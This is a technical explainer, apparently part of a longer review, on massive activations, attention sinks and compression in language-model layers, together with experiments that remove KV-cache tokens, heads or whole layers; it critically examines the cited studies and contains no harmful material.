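$$m_k \approx \lambda_k (x \cdot s)^2 = \lambda_k \lVert x \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

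where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and $s$, the trigger direction. Llama 2 7B has $d = 4{,}096$. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output averages $\lambda_k$. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gives $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, and a perfectly aligned input gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. The block can therefore produce enormous values for a few tokens while leaving most of the others almost unaffected.

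The massive coordinates share nearly the same vector $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. If two of them have eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.25, the block writes 1,024 and −512 when $\cos^2\theta = 0.5$. Halving $\cos^2\theta$ to 0.25 halves both values, to 512 and −256, so their ratio stays the same.

This derivation applies to only one kind of feed-forward block, and the details differ between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an explanation proposed earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. It instead identifies a gating channel whose value must be large enough, or in some models small enough, for the feed-forward block to produce massive activations. In GPT-2 models, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes the largest growth in the first token's norm, from about 500 to 3,600,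 to attention in an early layer. There is therefore stronger evidence that some early block makes the first token's norm very large than that every model does so by the same arithmetic.

### Where massive activations begin and end

Sun and colleagues number attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so blocks 1 and 2 make up layer 1. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 (the feed-forward block of layer 2) introduces the massive activations, and block 62 (the feed-forward block of layer 31) cancels them. The table converts block numbers to layer numbers for five models.

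| Model | Layers | Massive activations introduced | Massive activations cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

A feed-forward block introduces the massive activations in all five models. The activations persist through the intermediate layers because each block only adds to the residual stream, and the values these layers add to the same coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than those already there.

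Near the output, one or more blocks write values similar in size to the massive activations and opposite in sign. The weights can match the massive activations this closely because the first token receives nearly the same values in every text.

### From a huge vector to a constant key

Normalisation reduces massive activations before they enter an attention head. If we ignore the learned gains, it limits every coordinate to at most $\sqrt{d}$ and, as shown earlier, shrinks the token's other coordinates almost to zero.

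For example, suppose two different tokens each have massive activations of 1,000 and 500 in the same two coordinates. Their other 4,094 coordinates have sizes of about 1 and are unrelated. After normalisation, the massive coordinates become about 57 and 29, and the rest become about 0.06. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997. Without the two massive coordinates, it would be close to zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the streams of tokens with massive activations differed before the amplifying block and pointed in almost the same direction after it.

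The key inherits this uniformity. Multiplying $x$ by $W_K$ adds up the rows of the matrix, each weighted by one coordinate of $x$. If only a few coordinates matter, only a few rows contribute:

$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx \sum_{i \in C} x_i\, W_K[i]$$

Here $C$ is the set of massive coordinates and $W_K[i]$ is row $i$ of $W_K$. Sun and colleagues found that the sink keys in a head usually occupy only one or two dimensions, out of 128 in a Llama 2 7B head. The sink key therefore depends on the weights and hardly at all on the text.

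#### Why some heads attend to it

A fixed key attracts attention only if queries point towards it. According to Sun and colleagues, most queries in a sink head are closer to the sink key than to ordinary keys, while in other heads they are closer to ordinary keys. The same token can therefore be a strong sink in one head and receive little attention in another in the same layer.

Their evidence includes a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of queries and keys from one head of each kind. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances between groups, the plot is more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it. Gu and colleagues measured the keys and queries more directly and found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys are much shorter than other keys, but their cosine similarity with the queries is large enough to compensate.

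Suppose a query would give a score of 30 to a key of length 1 pointing in the same direction. An ordinary key of length 1 and cosine 0.1 with the query then scores 3, while a sink key of length 0.3 and cosine 0.8 scores 7.2. The sink therefore receives about 67 times ($e^{4.2}$) as much weight as each ordinary token. With 100 such ordinary tokens, the sink receives 40% of the attention.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on omni-modal models, which process several kinds of input such as text, images and sound. Setting the largest coordinate of the sink keys to zero, while leaving the rest unchanged, substantially reduced attention to the sink tokens across layers. This is consistent with the account that a few dimensions play a key role in attention sinks, although the coordinate set to zero may not be one of the dimensions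 that Sun and colleagues identified.

### Why attending to the sink writes so little

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token also has much shorter value vectors than ordinary tokens. Normalisation gives every token's input the same length before the learned gains are applied, so the gains and $W_V$ must together shrink vectors that point in the direction of the first token's input. Ordinary tokens' inputs point in other directions, so the same gains and matrix can give them values of normal size.

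The attention weight on the sink can therefore control the size of a head's output. Suppose the sink's value is zero and the weighted average of the other tokens' values has length 1. If the sink's share of the attention rises from 30% to 95% while the proportions among the other tokens stay the same, the length of the mixed value falls from 0.7 to 0.05, making the head's output 14 times smaller.

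In practice, sink values are small but not zero. They are also nearly constant, so the head adds a small vector in nearly the same direction at every token that attends to the sink. The omni-modal study describes this as a shared bias term and finds that the small values still have structure. A head that attends mostly to a sink can therefore still affect the output, but it adds little information about the current text.

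Punctuation and other delimiters also attract attention. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that their values are smaller than those of most tokens but larger than that of the start-of-text marker. The marker has no meaning of its own, so its value has nothing useful to pass on.

### Massive activations, sinks and compression together

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connected massive activations to another pattern in the middle layers. Earlier research had found that the streams of all the tokens in a text, taken together, vary along unusually few directions there. To measure this, researchers stack the stream vectors into a matrix with one row per token and calculate its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$. The squared singular values show how much of the matrix's total squared length lies along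 each of a set of perpendicular directions:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

If $H$ is low, the stream vectors lie mostly along a few directions, and the researchers call the streams compressed. $H$ differs from attention entropy, which describes a head's weights.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first token's norm, the sink ratio and this entropy at each layer of six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. They used 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They also tested LLaMA3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, but on only one problem. In the smaller models except Gemma 7B, the first token's norm typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, usually within the first six layers. The sink ratio rose towards 1 and the entropy fell at about the same depth.

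In each model, this always happened at the same layer, which was layer 6 in Pythia 410M. During that model's training, all three changes first appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and continued to occur together.

Changes in the first token's norm from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and a correlation of 0.58 with changes in the sink ratio one layer later. The one-layer delay makes sense because a feed-forward block can only affect attention in the layers above it.

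#### The bound on compression

The correlation with entropy is so strong partly because mathematics requires it. Let $M$ be the first token's squared norm and $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. Let $\alpha$ be the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof is short. The largest squared singular value is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, the total is $M$ from the first token plus $\alpha R$ from the others, so the maximum cannot be smaller. With $c = M/R$, it follows that the largest share $p_1$ is at least $p = (c + \alpha)/(c + 1)$. When $p$ is at least $1/r$, the entropy of a matrix with $r$ non-zero singular values is limited by

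$$H \le -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

The first two terms measure the split between the main direction and the rest. The last term is the contribution of the rest if it is spread as evenly as possible. The table gives the bound for 100 tokens, 99 of which have length 1 and are perpendicular to the first.

| Length of the first token | Largest share is at least | Entropy is at most (nats) |
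|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0015 |

The bound is loose when all tokens have similar norms and very tight when one token's norm is much larger than the rest. In Pythia 410M, averaged over 100 text samples, the bound nearly equalled the measured entropy between layers 6 and 16.

However, the theorem does not show that the ordinary tokens become more alike. In the last row of the table, the entropy would be almost zero even if the other 99 vectors were all perpendicular to one another. The massive token hides their variety, much as a strong sink hides how a head spreads its remaining attention. Removing the first token from the matrix and recalculating the entropy would show whether the ordinary tokens are also compressed.

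The proof also covers only the case of one massive token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that with several massive tokens, most of the squared length would still lie in a few dimensions, though not necessarily in one.

#### Preventing the massive activations

One experiment tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks by removing the feed-forward block's write to the first token in the layers where these activations normally appear. It left all other tokens and the attention output untouched. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the write in layer 1 alone kept the first token's norm to at most twice that of other tokens. The sink ratio, normally 0.85 to 1.0 in the affected layers, fell to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

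Qwen2 7B builds up its massive activations in more than one step, and the researchers had to intervene in layers 4 and 5. Sun and colleagues find that the two blocks that introduce massive activations in Qwen2.5 7B are in the same layers. In Pythia 410M, the intervention covered layers 6 to 8. Removing one step only partly reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

In Pythia 410M, the intervention removed the massive activations and the compression, but the sinks remained. Massive activations cause sinks in LLaMA3 8B, as far as this test can show, but sinks in Pythia 410M must be able to form another way. This exception does not affect the bound on compression, which does not concern attention.

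#### Three phases

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to divide a model into three phases: mix, compress and refine. In the mix phase, which covers up to about the first 20% of the depth, attention is broad. Their mixing score, which averages attention entropy over tokens and heads, starts at about 0.70–0.75 and then falls abruptly to 0.3–0.4. In some models the mix phase lasts only one layer.

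In the middle phase, from about 20% to 85% of the depth, massive activations are present and many heads attend to the sink. The researchers ranked 20,000 web documents by sink strength and compared the strongest with the weakest. Attention to the sink differed in the middle and late layers, but the mixing score of the early layers barely changed. The onset of massive activations thus depends on the model, while how many heads attend to the sink, and how strongly, also depends on the text. The researchers suggest that sinks stop tokens from mixing too much, an idea from the theory of deep attention stacks.

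In the final phase, the first token's norm levels off or falls, while the norms of ordinary tokens have been growing since around 40–60% of the depth. The ratio between them drops from over 1,000 to less than 10. Many heads then attend to the current token or the one just before it, so attention can remain concentrated after the sinks weaken. Bloom 1.7B, the only model compared on this measure that does not encode position by rotating queries and keys, instead returns to broad mixing.

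#### Models that reach the same pattern differently

Gemma 7B shows that the relative size of a token's norm matters more than its sudden growth. All the model's tokens start with very large norms, which the researchers attribute to the initial vectors. The ordinary tokens then shrink, leaving the first one much larger by comparison, and this difference produces compression and sinks without a jump in the first token's norm. The ordinary tokens grow again near the output.

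In GPT OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, every head has an alternative to the sink: a learned extra score that can absorb attention without selecting any token. The models still develop massive activations and sinks at the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest this happens because the extra score has no value vector, so a head cannot use it to write a constant bias. The sinks alternate between strong and weak from one layer to the next, probably because every other layer restricts attention to nearby tokens, which often excludes the first token.

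#### What the middle layers are good for

The three phases also correspond to how useful each layer is for different tasks. On 32 tests of text embeddings, which use a model's internal vectors for jobs such as search and classification, performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth, where it was 10–20% better than in early or late layers. Next-word prediction kept improving to the end. When the researchers converted each layer's stream directly into predictions, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at full depth. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions mostly stayed flat until 40–60% of the depth.

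Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues infer that compression helps embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail. The matching depths are consistent with this, but low entropy caused by one massive token does not by itself show that the other tokens have lost detail. Middle layers may be useful for embeddings for reasons largely unrelated to the first token.

### Does it all start in one layer?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations begin abruptly in one layer, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. They locate it at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B, the layer was the same for mathematics, logic, question answering and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. After that layer, the first token's residual stream kept nearly the same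 norm and direction across texts.

They found that the normalisation step before the feed-forward block in the same layer also contributes to the massive activations. Its learned gains enlarge the first token much more than other tokens because the first token's large coordinates coincide with large gains. Sun and colleagues include this effect in the feed-forward matrices. When Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation step, the massive activations became much smaller but did not disappear. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values still arose in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones.

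That last result makes it hard to call the layer the only source. Studies also disagree about where the onset is. Sun and colleagues found a second introducing block in layer 5 of Qwen2.5 7B. For LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in layer 1, and Gu and colleagues found a much larger first-token norm from layer 2 onwards. Shi and colleagues put the onset at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 in its instruction-tuned version. The models are not identical, but part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of onset. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the norm of the massive token continues to rise after the chosen layer, whereas in Qwen3 it peaks sharply.

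Some tokens become sinks much later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that look ordinary until about layer 22. Their residual streams then become very large and their keys and values become short, as happens at the first token. Secondary sinks are weak or absent in small base models. A single onset layer therefore describes the first token well in some models but does not account for every sink.

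#### Weakening the sink

In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found clear sinks in layer 8, immediately after the onset. They tested a method that weakens these sinks by changing only the first token's input to attention. In the onset layer and later layers, it zeroes the coordinates of that input with the largest normalisation gains. For mathematics and safety tests, they changed only the onset layer. The table shows average accuracy on five general benchmarks after they fine-tuned the model (trained it further on example tasks).

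| Share of coordinates set to zero | Mask added only when testing | Mask also used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 50% | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 70% | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The researchers conclude that weakening a sink improves performance and removing it harms performance, but the evidence for harm is much stronger. Setting every coordinate to zero lowered the score by more than 26 points when the model had not trained with the change, while the largest gain from weakening was about half a point. In Llama 3.1 8B, weakening the sink only at test time slightly reduced accuracy on all five benchmarks tested. When the researchers also used the mask in fine-tuning, three scores rose and two fell.

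Fine-tuning with the complete mask recovered most of the loss in Qwen3-4B, so much of the harm may come from suddenly removing an input that the trained weights depend on. The complete mask also removes everything else that heads read from the first token, so it does not isolate the effect of the sink.

On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, masking random coordinates reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 56.0%, while masking the largest activations reduced it to 49.2%, about chance. This supports the idea that the massive coordinates carry the constant signal the heads use.

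### What the mechanism leaves unexplained

Massive activations are a good explanation for why attention entropy often drops sharply after the first few layers, but they explain much less about the layers before the drop. A head can attend narrowly without a sink, so the absence of massive activations does not by itself make early attention diffuse. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, layer 1 had the lowest entropy of any layer.

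Sinks can also exist before massive activations. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found many heads with sinks in layer 1, where tokens have not yet exchanged any information. The sink was always the start-of-text marker, whose initial vector is the same in every text, so its key is constant without any amplification. Even in Qwen3-4B, a sink was visible in the attention of layer 7, which runs before that layer's feed-forward block. Shi and colleagues think the first token's stream had already settled on a fixed direction by then.

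Massive activations also do not explain why attention broadens again in the middle layers of LLaMA3.2-1B. They normally persist through these layers, and a constant sink key is available throughout, so the rise in entropy must come from changes in the queries, the ordinary keys or the way heads divide their remaining attention. The constant key explains why a head can attend to the sink at any depth, but not how many heads do so in each layer.

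The small value vectors of sink tokens do not fully explain the size of attention outputs. In Llama 3.1, the relative size of attention's output falls sharply near the middle of the network, many layers after the first token's norm becomes large in LLaMA3 8B. If sinks cause this drop, they must also become stronger near the middle.

Sinks can also form without massive activations. In GPT-2 models modified to run without normalisation, the first token's norm no longer stands out, but some bias towards attending to it may remain. When Sun and colleagues trained models with other forms of normalisation, massive activations largely disappeared, but many heads still had sinks.

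## What happens when tokens, heads or layers are removed

Researchers test whether a model depends on what a layer does by deleting stored tokens from particular layers, switching off individual heads or skipping whole layers, and then seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Most of the token experiments come from attempts to save memory, so they mainly report benchmark scores and explain less about why the scores change. They are still the most detailed evidence of how much context each layer uses.

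### Removing tokens from the KV cache

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) estimate in *SimLayerKV* that the KV cache of Llama 2 7B takes up about 62.5 gigabytes for an input of 128,000 tokens, nearly five times as much memory as the model's weights. Deleting a token from one layer's cache stops later tokens from attending to it in that layer, but they can still attend to it in other layers. A compression method can therefore give each layer its own budget of tokens to keep.

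#### Budgets based on attention spread

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ZigZagKV*, give larger budgets to layers that spread their attention more widely. For each head, they count the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of its attention. They average this count over the heads in layer $l$ to get $n_l$, and then set the layer's budget:

$$B_l = B_{\min} + (B - B_{\min})\, L\, \frac{n_l}{\sum_k n_k}$$

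$L$ is the number of layers, $B$ is the average budget and $B_{\min}$ is a floor that protects layers with very concentrated attention. Suppose a model has four layers that need 400, 100, 200 and 100 tokens. With $B = 256$ and $B_{\min} = 64$, they receive 448, 160, 256 and 160. Each head then keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt.

In instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, tested on 200 questions that require information from several documents, $n_l$ was high in the lower layers, fell in the middle, rose in the higher layers and then fell again. This resembles the entropy profile of small Llama and Qwen models, as expected, since $n_l$ and entropy both measure spread.

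The study also measured how many tokens each layer must keep for its attention output to stay at least 90% similar to the original. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest layers needed the fewest tokens, and the number grew with depth. In Mistral 7B, it rose throughout. So the bottom layers, which had the broadest attention, also had the output that was easiest to reproduce from a few tokens.

Zhong and colleagues do not explain this reversal, but averaging value vectors could produce it. Suppose a head attends equally to 1,000 tokens, so that 90% of its attention is spread over 900 of them. If each value vector combines a shared part of length 1 with an unrelated part of length 1, the unrelated parts largely cancel in the average. The average over any five tokens then has a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the average over all 1,000. Without the shared part, reaching the same similarity takes more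 than 800 tokens.

A budget based on attention can keep more tokens than a broad head needs, but it can also keep far too few for a sink head. Suppose a head gives 92% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.01, while the average value vector of the other tokens has length 1 and points in a perpendicular direction. A budget that keeps 90% of the attention could keep only the sink, and the resulting output would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.11 with the original.

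ZigZagKV nevertheless uses the attention count, and the choice of layer budgets made little difference in its tests. It was compared with PyramidKV, which gives lower layers more tokens, and SnapKV, which gives all layers the same number. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Mistral 7B scored 48.0 with its full cache. With an average of 256 tokens per layer, it scored 45.3 with ZigZagKV, 45.1 with PyramidKV and 44.8 with SnapKV. With 2,048 tokens, the three scores were within 0.1 of each other. These averages are too close to show which layers need the most context.

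#### Layers that attend to the beginning and end

SimLayerKV (Zhang et al.) uses a simpler rule. It calls a layer "lazy" if most of its attention goes to the first few tokens, which often act as sinks, and the 1,024 most recent ones. The threshold for LLaMA3-8B was 90% of the attention. Lazy layers cache only those tokens, while other layers cache all tokens. In one example, layer 21 was lazy. A layer that was lazy for the first generated token usually stayed lazy for the rest of the answer, but the set of lazy layers can change with the prompt.

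To test the "lazy" label, the researchers trimmed the caches of lazy layers in one run and of a similar number of other layers in another. Scores on six LongBench tasks fell by an average of 1.5% in the first run and 7.4% in the second. Trimming the same number of caches at random or according to a pyramid schedule also lowered scores more than trimming lazy layers did. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to which layers need the middle of a long text.

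The comparison is less informative about how much lazy layers contribute. By definition, a lazy layer in LLaMA3-8B gives less than a tenth of its attention to the tokens that trimming deletes, while other layers give them more. A trimmed layer also still attends to nearby tokens and writes to the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that these layers can work without most distant tokens, but it doesn't test whether the model can work without the layers.

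Trimming also lowered scores much more on some tasks than on others. On RULER, a set of artificial long-context tests, Mistral 7B found a single hidden item in 32,000 tokens as reliably after trimming as before (96.7% against 96.6%), but its score for listing the most common words in the text fell from 75.1 to 48.6. In texts of 4,000 tokens, its score for answering several retrieval queries at once fell from 99.3 to 84.0. Zhang and colleagues suggest that which layers count as lazy should ideally depend on the number of queries, but their method trims the same layers regardless.

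#### The same tokens in different layers

A layer can need only a few tokens but still have to search the whole text to find them. Hao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniKV*, examined whether other layers can reuse the results of one layer's search. They selected the tokens that received the most attention in one layer and added up the attention those tokens received in each of the next 8 or 16 layers. In Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, this total was high from a fairly shallow layer onwards, even for layers 16 apart.

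OmniKV selects tokens from the whole text in only three "filter" layers and reuses those selections in the layers that follow. In Llama 3 8B, the filter layers are 3, 9 and 19. Layers 1 and 2 also use full attention because attention is less sparse there. The layer after each filter layer uses full attention too, but only to give the computer time to load the selected tokens. The other 24 layers attend to less than 10% of the tokens.

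The important tokens change more from one generated token to the next. When a model answered a question about the Apollo 11 mission, the 12 tokens with the most attention at two points in the answer had only the start-of-text marker in common. OmniKV therefore keeps every token in ordinary computer memory and makes a new selection at each step. A method that deletes tokens permanently may discard some that become important a few sentences later.

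Sinks probably inflate the similarity that Hao and colleagues report. If the first token receives 60% of the attention in every layer, any selection that includes it scores at least 0.6 in every later layer, even if the remaining attention goes to different tokens in each layer. Counting the tokens two selections share avoids this problem, because a sink then has the same weight as any other token.

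*HyLRA* (Ai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the most-attended tokens overlap between layers in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on a text of 60,000 tokens. It compared the 2,048 tokens with the most attention in each layer, for every pair of layers. Consecutive layers often shared a large proportion of these tokens, especially deeper in the model, whereas two random selections of this size would share about 3%. This overlap is better evidence that the same tokens recur across layers than a sum of attention weights is.

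#### Sensitive and tolerant layers

Ai and colleagues divide layers into sensitive ones, which need full attention, and tolerant ones, which can work with a selection of tokens. To show the difference, they limited one layer of Qwen3-32B to its 2,048 most important tokens, left all earlier layers unchanged, and measured the error in the next layer's input. The normalised error was 0.25 for layer 1 and 0.016 for layer 8. They report results for only these two layers, so the experiment does not show at which layer sensitivity ends.

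HyLRA chooses which layers get full attention by the overlap between layers' token selections, not by this error. A layer may reuse an earlier layer's tokens if the overlap exceeds a threshold; otherwise it has to search the whole text. An algorithm finds the schedule with the fewest full searches, breaking ties by the most total overlap.

For example, suppose the threshold is 60%. Layer 2 shares 40% of its important tokens with layer 1, while layers 3 and 4 share 80% and 70% of theirs with layer 2. Layers 1 and 2 then use full attention, and layers 3 and 4 reuse layer 2's selection. Layer 2 might work well with only its own most important tokens, and it needs full attention only because too few of them match layer 1's. A "sensitive" layer in the final schedule is therefore one whose important tokens differ too much from an earlier layer's to reuse that layer's selection, which is a different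 property from the one measured in Qwen3-32B.

The schedule was tested on LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 44.33 | 45.73 |
| Full search at a fixed interval of three layers | 42.54 | 40.76 |
| HyLRA | 46.32 | 45.03 |

In DeepSeek-R1, HyLRA answered only ten more questions correctly than full attention, and it scored lower on the longest texts (40.74 against 45.37). It beat the fixed schedule by about four points in both models, which suggests that the position of the full searches matters. However, some of that advantage may come from doing more full searches, since HyLRA generated text slightly more slowly than the fixed schedule.

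#### Budgets for heads instead of layers

A layer budget assumes that the heads in a layer have similar needs. *HeteroCache* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the tokens that heads attended to most. These tokens overlapped much more between heads in the same layer than between heads in different layers. This need not contradict OmniKV, which ranks each token by its highest attention weight in any head. A token can rank highly there in layer after layer even if a different kind of head attends to it each time.

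Heads in the same layer also differed in how long they kept attending to the same tokens. Over 100 generated tokens, some heads kept attending to the prompt tokens they had initially selected, while others quickly shifted to different tokens. HeteroCache allocates more tokens to the heads that shift, in inverse proportion to a stability score between 0 and 1. If three heads score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive about 18%, 27% and 55% of the tokens available to the three of them. Heads that are both changeable and unlike any other in their layer keep all their tokens.

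On LongBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.77 with full attention. With half the cache, it scored 49.42 with HeteroCache, 49.22 with OmniKV and 49.16 with CAKE, which sets cache budgets by layer. The methods differed much more on Qwen2.5 14B when only 30% of the cache remained. It scored 49.97 with HeteroCache, 46.48 with OmniKV and 46.92 with CAKE, compared with 50.55 with full attention.

Differences between heads may therefore matter most when memory is limited. However, HeteroCache also retrieves deleted tokens when attention shifts, and CAKE does not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of head budgets.

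#### Which layers need the most?

The studies give different answers partly because they define need differently.

| Study | Models | What the layer has to preserve | Layers that need the most tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 90% of the attention weight | The lowest, with a second rise in the higher layers |
| Zhong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 90% similarity of the attention output | The deepest |
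| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | Benchmark scores after trimming | Those that attend to the middle of the text, which vary with the input |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Yi-9B | Attention weight in later layers | The shallowest |
| Ai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | The next layer's input | Layer 1 more than layer 8 |

Results disagree most about the lowest layers. Preserving these layers' attention weights takes many tokens, but in Llama 3.1 8B, preserving their output takes few. In Qwen3-32B, even 2,048 tokens did not preserve the effect of layer 1 on the next layer. These results come from different models and measure different things. The next layer's input depends on the attention output's direction, its size relative to the residual stream, and how the feed-forward block changes any error.

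There is better agreement that attention does not follow a single steady trend from the bottom layer to the top. Attention spread falls and then rises again, which layers are lazy depends on the input, and OmniKV places its filter layers at different depths in different models.

### Masking four broad heads in Qwen3-0.6B

Chen and colleagues tested whether heads with high attention entropy are useful by masking them. In Qwen3-0.6B, they masked the four heads with consistently high entropy and, for comparison, the three with consistently low entropy and four random sets of heads. Two of the random sets matched the high-entropy group in number of heads and number of layers, and the other two matched the low-entropy group. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers.

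| Heads masked | Layers of the masked heads | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU | NarrativeQA | Needle retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 | 32 | 50.5 | 13.7 | 81 |
| Four high-entropy heads | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 5 | 7 | 18 | 11.0 | 69 |
| Three low-entropy heads | 4, 25, 28 | 25 | 29 | 46 | 14.2 | 80 |
| Random set 1 | 4, 4, 4, 21 | 20 | 37 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 83 |
| Random set 2 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 24 | 32 | 47 | 12.2 | 72 |
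| Random set 3 | 1, 4, 21 | 25 | 32 | 46 | 12.6 | 74 |
| Random set 4 | 2, 10, 23 | 23 | 27 | 50.5 | 14.5 | 84 |

MATH-500 and GSM8K are mathematics tests, NarrativeQA asks questions about stories, and needle retrieval asks for a fact hidden in a long text. Which heads are masked evidently matters far more than how many. The four high-entropy heads are less than 1% of the model's 448 heads, but masking them cut its mathematics score by more than three quarters, far more than masking any other set did. By contrast, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues switched off more than 12% of heads in other models with almost no loss on MMLU.

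The researchers conclude that high-entropy heads are hubs that combine information for reasoning. The experiment shows that these four heads matter, but not that their entropy is the reason. Three of them are in layer 1, and no control removes three heads from that layer. Random set 3 removes one, along with heads in layers 4 and 21. The four heads may matter because their attention is broad, because most of them are in the first layer, or because of something else they have in common.

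One of the controls also contains a mistake. The random sets supposedly exclude the four high-entropy heads, but set 2 includes one of them, head 6 of layer 2. Masking it along with the set's three other heads left GSM8K at 32 and lowered MATH-500 only from 27 to 24, so losing the layer 2 head is not enough to cause the collapse in mathematics. The cause must be the three high-entropy heads in layer 1 or the combination of all four.

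Needle retrieval, however, fell to 72 when set 2 was masked and to 74 when set 3 was masked, close to the 69 that remained after masking all the high-entropy heads. On this test, masking the high-entropy heads was not clearly more harmful than masking other heads in the lower layers. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. If each benchmark used 100 questions, as the entropy measurements did, the apparent improvement in GSM8K from 32 to 37 with set 1 amounts to five answers.

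#### Why layer 1 is a special case

The position of the masked heads could explain a large effect even if they had no special role in reasoning. A change in layer 1 alters the input to the other 27 layers, each of which can amplify the error. Two of the three low-entropy heads are in layers 25 and 28. Masking them can disrupt far less, because only three layers follow layer 25 and a change in layer 28 affects only the final prediction.

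The MMLU result also suggests general damage. The masked model scored 18, below the score of about 25 expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost the ability to reason could still have guessed, so the masked model may have stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

The effect may also depend on how the heads are masked. A head that averages many tokens can output nearly the same vector for every text. Setting its output to zero removes both this constant vector and any information about the particular text, and later layers may rely on the constant because it was always present during training. Replacing the output with its average over many texts would preserve the constant. If the scores then recovered, the heads would be important mainly for supplying that constant.

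Researchers could separate the effects of entropy and depth by masking narrower heads in layer 1 and, in a separate test, the broadest heads in a deeper layer. If entropy matters more, masking the broad deeper heads should reduce performance much more than masking the narrower layer 1 heads. If depth matters more, the reverse should happen. Repeating each test with several sets of heads from the same layer would show how much the result depends on the heads chosen.

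Chen and colleagues note that a pruning method called HIES removed high-entropy heads without destabilising performance, which gives some reason to doubt that such heads are always important. They point out that the evidence for HIES comes only from sentiment classification, which may not require information from many places in a text. That objection is reasonable, but it implies that the importance of high-entropy heads depends on the task, and possibly on the model and layer.

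### Skipping whole layers

To skip a layer, Csordás and colleagues pass the residual stream that enters it directly to the next one. Let $c_l$ be the vector that a later layer $l$ normally adds to the stream, including both its attention and feed-forward outputs, and let $\bar c_l$ be what it adds after the skip. The effect of the skip on that layer is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

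They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, in case a model uses some layers only rarely. Most of the experiments used ten GSM8K problems.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the model could greatly change the outputs of later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect. The effect was measured as the largest change at any token, so even the most affected token changed relatively little when a second-half layer was skipped.

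Part of this follows from the fact that later layers in Llama 3.1 make relatively small writes, so skipping one barely changes the next layer's input. Yet skipping a later layer changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. The output matrix can evidently be sensitive to small changes that have little effect on other layers.

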